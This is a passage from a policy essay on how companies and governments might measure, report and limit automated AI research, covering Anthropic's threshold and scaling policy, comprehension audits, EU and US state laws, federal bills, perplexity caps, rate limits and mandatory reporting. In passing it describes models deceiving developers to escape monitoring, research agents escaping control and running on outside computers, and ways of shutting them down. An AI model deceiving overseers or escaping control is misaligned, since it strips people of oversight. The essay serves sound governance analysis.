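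The condition about causes is easier to meet because it requires only that AI plausibly made a large contribution. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase would easily satisfy it, even though Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Anthropic seems to think the threshold is close. According to Cotra, it stated in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in an S-1 to avoid being sued later, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning about the threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a formal finding. But "imminently" is unusually specific for such a warning, and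 lawyers probably wouldn't have included it if the company thought the threshold was years away.

Cotra's argument seems reasonable but isn't conclusive. Based on public evidence, Anthropic is close enough to its threshold that whether it has crossed the threshold depends on the baseline and on how much certainty the rule requires, and the company chooses both.

### What would happen next

If Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold, it wouldn't have to stop training a model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had previously pledged to stop at a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive argued that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

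*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is fair, but it also shows how little protection a voluntary halt offers, because the company is most likely to drop the promise when the race is closest, which is probably when a halt would matter most.

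Under the current policy, a model that crosses the threshold is "highly capable". If the risk report on such a model omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation review a nearly complete version. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. METR has already done much of this work, so the requirement might add little.

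The other effect is that Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safety measures, it promises to match those measures, again delaying development if necessary.

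Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Anthropic can't easily prove that OpenAI and Google are far behind, and it would need detailed knowledge of their safety measures to know that all of those measures were adequate. In the more likely case, where rivals are close and their precautions are uncertain, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but doesn't commit to one.

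The policy also recommends measures for every developer at this point, though Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. Each developer should be able to argue, for example, that even its own chief executive couldn't get around the rules on internal use and help cause a catastrophe. Its security would probably have to withstand attacks by well-funded governments.

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The Trust can request an outside review and approves the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies already create similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that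 the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The people who decide whether the threshold has been crossed also have a strong interest in the answer. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that its models build their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Reaching the threshold that is supposed to make Anthropic more cautious is therefore also a business goal. Its executives may still judge honestly. The responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said after METR's assessment that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

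Faster AI research has not so far led to a general slowdown in development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic would not release one internal model that appeared stronger than its best Mythos model, but that it was not slowing development broadly.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues would instead base a threshold on how well the researchers understand what they are building. In their *comprehension audits*, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new training method or the conclusions of an experiment. The people responsible for it must then explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis.

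The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and to know the main findings well. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. No one person would have to know everything, as long as somebody on the team understands each important part.

If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw the affected releases.

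This has all four parts of a threshold, and the consequence is proportionate because one failed audit stops one project rather than a whole company. Auditors would check only a sample. If a company had 1,000 pieces of work in a year and 10% of them were pieces nobody understood, 30 random audits would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the share were 1%, the chance would be about 26%.

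Some evidence also supports the proposal. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments are only a rough measure of reviewers' attention, and open-source projects may differ from private companies. Still, Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher they quote, admits he barely looks at raw code any more.

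The audits wouldn't limit speed directly. If AI tools got better at explaining their work, researchers might pass even as the pace of progress doubled again. An auditor also has to judge how much understanding is enough, which is less objective than counting operations. And a team could pass an audit of a dangerous experiment because it understands the experiment well.

A more basic weakness of concrete limits is that they may not capture the danger they are meant to prevent. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but the researchers doubted that anyone could define good red lines for it. One argued that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's difficulties with the word "double" suggest that this researcher has a point,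 though a vague line is even easier to ignore.

### What the law requires now

Automated research usually starts with models that the public can't use, so a law that applies only at release will miss much of it. Bodkin and colleagues add that some recent high-profile incidents involved models that companies had not publicly deployed.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market. Its introductory text exempts a model used purely for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps train the company's next commercial model could be considered essential to a product, but the text doesn't settle this.

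EU law requires developers of the most capable models on the market to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider, and loss of human control among the risks they must always assess. It doesn't set a level at which automated research becomes unacceptable. Instead, developers set their own risk levels and estimate when their models will reach the next one.

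California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, requiring large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. They must report some incidents even if the model is not public, such as when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

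But the law defines catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Doubling the speed of AI research doesn't meet this definition, so a company wouldn't have to report that agents now do most of its research, though it might have to report a research agent that escaped its control.

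Companies also write their own frameworks, which the law then requires them to follow. But Anthropic handles the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its voluntary doubling rule wouldn't necessarily break California law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

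New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it follows the California law closely, including on risks from internal use. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither law sets a threshold for automated research.

| | Internal use | Automated research | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly covered, mainly for models that are also on the market | A capability that signatories should consider | A fixed level, or the share of research that AI does |
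| SB 53 | Risk framework, regular summaries to the state and some incident reports | Covered only if it could lead to a listed catastrophe | The share of research that AI does, or how fast models improve |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |

Anthropic's voluntary policy requires more than any of these laws in one respect. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than earlier models. Its regular risk reports must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A legislature could make these commitments legally binding on all leading developers without inventing a new measurement.

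### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their rules on internal use.

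The FRONTIER Act, a revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards for companies to meet in advance. Instead, a new regulator could gather evidence and act against a dangerous model. For automated research, this would spare Congress from choosing a numerical threshold now that it might get wrong, but much would depend on how willing officials were to use their power to block models.

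Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is a strong check on what reaches the public. If approval applied only at release, however, a company could use the model in its own research while it waited, or never release it at all. A three-month approval process would widen the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can use, without slowing the company's research.

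The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to regulating the speed-up. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see models long before release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might make them more careful with research agents that can reach outside systems.

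That last power is unusual because other rules mostly concern how dangerous a model is, not how quickly it arrived. It would also take the decision away from the companies. But the government would have to choose what to measure and what rate to allow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If progress continued at twice the earlier rate, developers would by then have made as much progress as they used to make in three years.

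### Limits on how capable AI can become

Some developers now argue for shared limits on AI ability. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

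OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next one. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

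Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, as if the model were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

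Perplexity has some advantages as a threshold. Developers can compute it as a single number without human graders. It may also saturate less abruptly than the benchmarks on which leading models already score near the maximum, because no model can predict every word of ordinary text and reach a perfect score.

Anthropic replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. He argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, however, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

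The last objection is the most damaging. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, not for predicting text, so a model can become a much better programmer with little change in its perplexity. A company that reached the limit in pre-training could move its chips to reinforcement learning. Its models would keep getting better at research, while officials who tracked only perplexity would think progress had stopped.

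Gaming could also be very simple. A company could reduce every probability by a fifth and spread the difference evenly over all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, typically 100,000 or more. The perplexity in the example would rise from 2.8 to about 3.5, but the model would still rank the possible tokens in the same order. If it always picked the most likely token, it would produce the same text as before. An inspector with full access could catch this trick, but might miss some subtler versions.

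Inspectors could still check perplexity alongside research tests and the amount of reinforcement learning. But Anthropic's objections make it a poor choice as the only measure used to decide whether a company may continue.

### Limits on how fast it gets there

GovAI recommends several ways to restrain an intelligence explosion, including a limit on how fast capabilities grow. The limit is meant to give people time to test and adapt to each generation of models before the next one appears. It doesn't require anyone to know which level of ability is too dangerous.

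The main difficulty is that officials can't read a rate from a single test. Suppose the law allowed 10 points of progress a year on some capability index, and each measured score had a standard error of 1 point. The difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 1.4. The table shows what officials would see if a company progressed at 15 points a year:

| Time since first test | Allowed progress | Actual progress | Excess | Excess in standard errors |
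|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 15 | 5 | 3.5 |

After three months, the excess could easily be due to chance. Officials would need about seven months to be reasonably confident that the company was breaking the limit, and by then it would be almost three points over. More accurate tests would help, and so would requiring the company to show that it was within the limit. A company might also hide its progress by testing weak versions of its models, so inspectors would need access to its best internal models.

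Other proposals would slow the feedback loop. Bodkin and colleagues mention one from Lifland and colleagues that would require companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. If a company now trains a new model every three months and immediately uses it to build the next, a three-month wait would double the length of each cycle. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so overall progress would slow by less than half. The same group's work also includes caps on research compute, and Amodei has proposed capability checkpoints.

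A company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of its pacing plan depends on the whole industry. GovAI also wants countries to reach agreements that would let them slow down together, and to develop ways to verify compliance before they need them.

GovAI's most direct proposal is for governments to monitor high-stakes experiments and develop a way to shut them down. It also wants AI research to take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no connection to the outside world. Isolation would make a shutdown easier because an agent could not keep running on outside computers. Officials would still need to know which of a company's thousands of experiments mattered, and have the legal power and technical means to stop one in time. A court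 order that took a month, for example, would come too late to stop a dangerous experiment that took a week.

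## Should governments track these tools at all

The case for tracking doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion being likely. It needs five weaker claims:

1. AI research could speed up a great deal without the public noticing.
2. Governments would need warning to prepare for the results.
3. They can get useful information at a tolerable cost.
4. Collecting it wouldn't make matters worse.
5. Somebody would act on it.

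### A speed-up behind closed doors

Toner and colleagues worry about "strategic surprise", in which companies might accelerate their research enormously with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the companies. Participants at their workshop disagreed about how likely this was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that people should start preparing.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them to themselves and four expected a public release. One reason for keeping them private was that chips are scarce. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in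 researchers' salaries. If so, customers would have to pay about ten times what the computing costs before selling access became a better deal than using it for research. Others thought companies would have to release their models because they need revenue to keep raising money. Field, Douglas and Krueger had invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than most.

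One objection is that these tools are ordinary software improvement. Some interviewees doubted that anyone could define self-improvement clearly enough to enforce a rule, since even optimising a compiler might count. Salvaggio argues that recent gains come largely from training models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics. The gains are real, but they don't show that models are acquiring the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of models improving themselves to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, so the loop amplifies noise unless something brings in variety.

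Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They and Salvaggio cite the same experiment, so it should count as evidence only once. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to a leading conference. The agents handled the engineering, but they stuck with approaches that had plainly failed, and expert reviewers rejected the papers they wrote.

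This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone, but much weaker evidence against a large speed-up in which people still choose the ideas. METR thinks such a speed-up has already happened at Anthropic. Many ordinary improvements can also add up to extremely fast progress. The objection shows that it would be silly to make companies report every faster kernel, but the first claim is only that a hidden acceleration *could* happen, and that seems right.

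### Whether a warning would help

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what AI can do. Even if AI found new drugs much faster, for example, they would still need years of clinical trials. If this is generally true, a government could watch AI spread through the economy without needing to know what was happening inside the laboratories. It could also spend its money on resilience, such as better cyber defences, which would be useful however fast AI advances.

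This argument is strong for medicine but weaker for crime, because an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. AISI also points out that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on the next. A fault missed now could therefore be harder to remove later.

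Even a modest acceleration would leave officials less time. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball thinks automated research might at least bring noticeably better models every one or two months, instead of every three or four. A government that needed six months to write new guidance would then be three to six models behind when it finished, compared with about two now.

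Governments currently don't have a good way to get this information. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes how Prime Minister Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. Even with AISI to advise him, he still relied on asking company executives how fast AI was progressing.

Toner and colleagues leave open whether AI that is very good at AI research would still need a lot of new data and practice before it could do much in other fields. The usefulness of a warning depends partly on the answer. If the AI did need them, the wider effects would come some time after research sped up, and a government could learn from company reports that this delay had begun. If the skills carried over immediately, the warning might come too late to be much use.

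Kapoor and colleagues want early notice of AI's possible effects, so they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They disagree with GovAI more about emphasis than about whether to look for warnings. GovAI puts visibility into the companies first, while Kapoor and colleagues think resilience is the most neglected defence.

### What the figures could settle, and what they would cost

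More data may not settle the dispute about an intelligence explosion, because both sides can reconcile the same evidence with their views. Toner and colleagues also describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to setting strategy. Officials could measure how quickly AI climbs it, but they might see little progress on the top rungs until shortly before full automation.

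A government can use the figures without settling that dispute. If a company's best internal model is nine months ahead of its public one, tests of the public model are a poor guide to what the company can do, whichever camp is right. Toner and colleagues think reporting this gap would be especially feasible now. They say the same of measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions, which they also rate as especially valuable. The two camps don't seem completely fixed. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment of Anthropic moved many people towards shorter timelines, though that doesn't prove they were right to move.

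Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay based on the same 25 interviews, reports that the researchers "universally agreed" on two priorities: visibility into AI development, and governments' capacity to forecast it. The original study is more cautious. Almost all of them favoured some form of transparency, but only five clearly said that they preferred it to fixed limits. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. (Bodkin and colleagues, apparently citing the same interviews, give 14.)

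The cost looks manageable for a large developer. METR's two and a half staff spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, or just over half a year of one person's time. This excludes the time Anthropic's employees spent on interviews and data, but it is still tiny for a company that took in $16.8 billion in revenue in one quarter. Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. At that rate, Anthropic would pay up to about $17 million a quarter, which would buy far more checking than METR did.

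The fixed cost of a report weighs more heavily on small companies than on large ones. This is a good reason to require reports only from frontier developers, but it doesn't justify exempting everyone.

### How tracking could backfire

At the CSET workshop, some people with government experience said that leading AI companies were already quite willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty to report could make these exchanges less frank, because company lawyers would start to check every answer. The reporting form could also become outdated. For example, a law passed in 2024 might well have covered training compute but not agents.

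Companies might be even less frank if they feared the consequences. According to Field, the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An executive who remembers this may report the least alarming of several defensible figures.

The figures could also encourage a race. In the 2025 interviews, a Chinese professor said that people in China thought an intelligence explosion was years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted practical applications that make money. If the US government announced that automated research had doubled a company's pace, Chinese companies might put much more effort into automating their own research. Rival American companies would have the same incentive.

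But Anthropic, OpenAI and METR already publish figures of this kind. A confidential report would add little to what rivals can already read, as long as it stayed confidential. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with detailed reports for the government and more general ones for the public. Asking for results rather than methods would also limit the damage from a leak.

Ball's deeper worry is that officials would go on to write safety standards. He thinks any standards written now would probably make things worse, because the technology is changing quickly and nobody knows what good standards would look like. He therefore considers trusting the companies, though not blindly, the best option available. This objection applies more to binding technical rules than to collecting information. Still, officials who collect alarming figures will come under pressure to act, and they may act badly.

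### Whether anyone would act

Suppose, as an invented example, that reporting costs companies and the government $50 million a year in total. There is a 1% chance each year that a hidden acceleration leads to a disaster, and a one-in-ten chance that a report prompts someone to prevent it. Tracking then pays for itself if the disaster would cost more than:

$50 million ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = $50 billion

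If the chance of a useful response is only one in a hundred, the disaster would have to cost $500 billion to justify the reports. If nobody would respond, no disaster is large enough to justify them.

A critic can reasonably ask what governments would use the information for. In Britain, after AISI briefed him on the risks, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants people to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check developers' work, and AI to be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Information can therefore lead to action even without a plan made in advance, but none of these goals includes a measurement that would trigger a particular response.

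GovAI proposes building the responses at the same time as the reporting system. Besides its proposals for slowing research, it wants emergency plans for major AI-driven cyberattacks, biological incidents, job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. It also wants countries to share incident reports. Building the responses and the reporting system together seems sensible, because an emergency plan can specify in advance which figures would trigger it.

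Field recommends that Congress question AI executives and senior researchers under oath. He also wants a government centre to run its own test of how long a task AI can complete, publish regular forecasts, and interview researchers anonymously. Finally, he recommends that the government fund research into verifying international agreements, because he thinks any limits would be practically unenforceable without it. According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

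Field argues that if the danger never arrives, preparation "will have cost us very little". That is fair for hearings, forecasts and reports, but not for a rule that would hold up useful research for years.

### Four options

| Option | What officials would learn | Cost | Main risk | Would it cover a narrow chip design tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | What companies announce, what public models can do, and leaks | Almost none at first | Missing an acceleration inside a company | Only if its maker advertises it |
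| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever each company chooses to measure and share | Low, or moderate with outside checks | Patchy or flattering figures | Possibly, but mostly the successes |
| Confidential mandatory reports | The same figures from every covered developer at regular intervals | Moderate, mainly staff time | Leaks, cautious lawyers and outdated questions | Yes, if a covered developer uses it on its own chips |
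| Licensing of some uses | Detailed plans before work begins | High, including delays | Banning the wrong things, or approving them too slowly | It could, as some export licences already do |

Even without tracking, employees could warn the government. But Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and automating AI research is legal. They suggest protections designed for employees of leading AI companies, like those in California's SB 53. They also suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about foreign companies. Such intelligence would be useful under any of the four options, because an American reporting law couldn't easily compel answers from a developer in China.

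Voluntary disclosure is closer to current practice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks now arise during development itself, but said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI hopes that good practice worked out with the companies can later become formal standards. The weakness of this approach is that companies have reasons to be selective about the figures they disclose. Salvaggio notes that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position may want investors to hear that its research is speeding up.

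Ball's proposal would make voluntary disclosure more reliable. Large companies have to publish their accounts, and people trust the accounts mainly because private auditors check them. SB 53 now requires AI companies to publish safety policies, but nobody checks whether the companies follow them. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused the company of breaking the law, and the argument took place on social media because no trusted body could settle it.

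Ball wants private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, to check whether developers keep their promises. These organisations would publish some findings and give others to the government, including reports on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security. No new law would be strictly necessary, because insurers could refuse to cover developers that hadn't passed a check. Ball acknowledges that the checks could become too expensive for new companies or become a formality, and that the industry could capture the organisations that do them. He discloses that he advises a research institute on AI verification and owns a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

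This is a good answer to the problem of trust, but it doesn't completely solve the problem of missing information. An auditor who checks a company's promises will learn little about automation if the company has promised nothing about it. Confidential mandatory reports would fill that gap, and Ball's organisations could check them. GovAI similarly combines required indicators with auditors who work inside the companies. Congress may not need to pass a new law for the reports, since Toner and colleagues think the government could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. Officials could perhaps start with a few of the 14 metrics from Chan and colleagues. They could keep the questions useful by revising them every year and continuing to talk to the companies informally.

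Licensing would give a government the most control. It could, for example, require approval before a company lets agents run experiments without human review. One bill now before Congress would instead require approval at release. But some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that enforcing hard limits on automated research would take authoritarian levels of control or unjustifiable surveillance. One also expected that any fixed limit would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Delay is a more practical problem. If a licence took three months and a company replaced its research agent every two, each agent would be out of date before the company was allowed to use it.

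On present evidence, mandatory confidential reports seem the best of the four options for frontier developers. They would give officials comparable figures without requiring them to know at what point the tools become dangerous. Licensing would require officials to know much more clearly which uses are dangerous, and the reports might help them learn this.

### Research agents or chip design tools

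The five claims fit a research agent at a frontier developer quite well, because the agent can speed up work within days, the company can keep it secret, and few outsiders would notice. They fit a narrow chip design tool much less well. Even if AI finishes a design quickly, manufacturing and installing the chips still take many months, and governments already have several ways to watch those steps.

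Chip design could still matter a lot in the long run if, as Forethought expects, better chips strengthen the feedback loop. But chip design is slow, so it needs less frequent monitoring. A developer that designs its own chips, such as Google, could report once a year how long its latest design took and how much of the work agents did. If design times suddenly fell by half, officials would normally still have months or years before large numbers of the new chips were in use.

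Governments have little reason to make Synopsys or a chip start-up file the same reports as a frontier developer. Most of their customers design chips for phones, cars and other products, so the reports would contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Export controls on some of this software are a separate question.

Google could likewise include AlphaEvolve's effects in its figures for AI research as a whole, without reporting separately on each kernel or circuit. Customers who use the tool for unrelated work would report nothing.

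The distinction between chip tools and research tools would be hard to apply to a single agent that designed a chip, wrote its kernels and ran training experiments on it. If a frontier developer had such an agent, the report should cover the whole agent, including its work on the chip.
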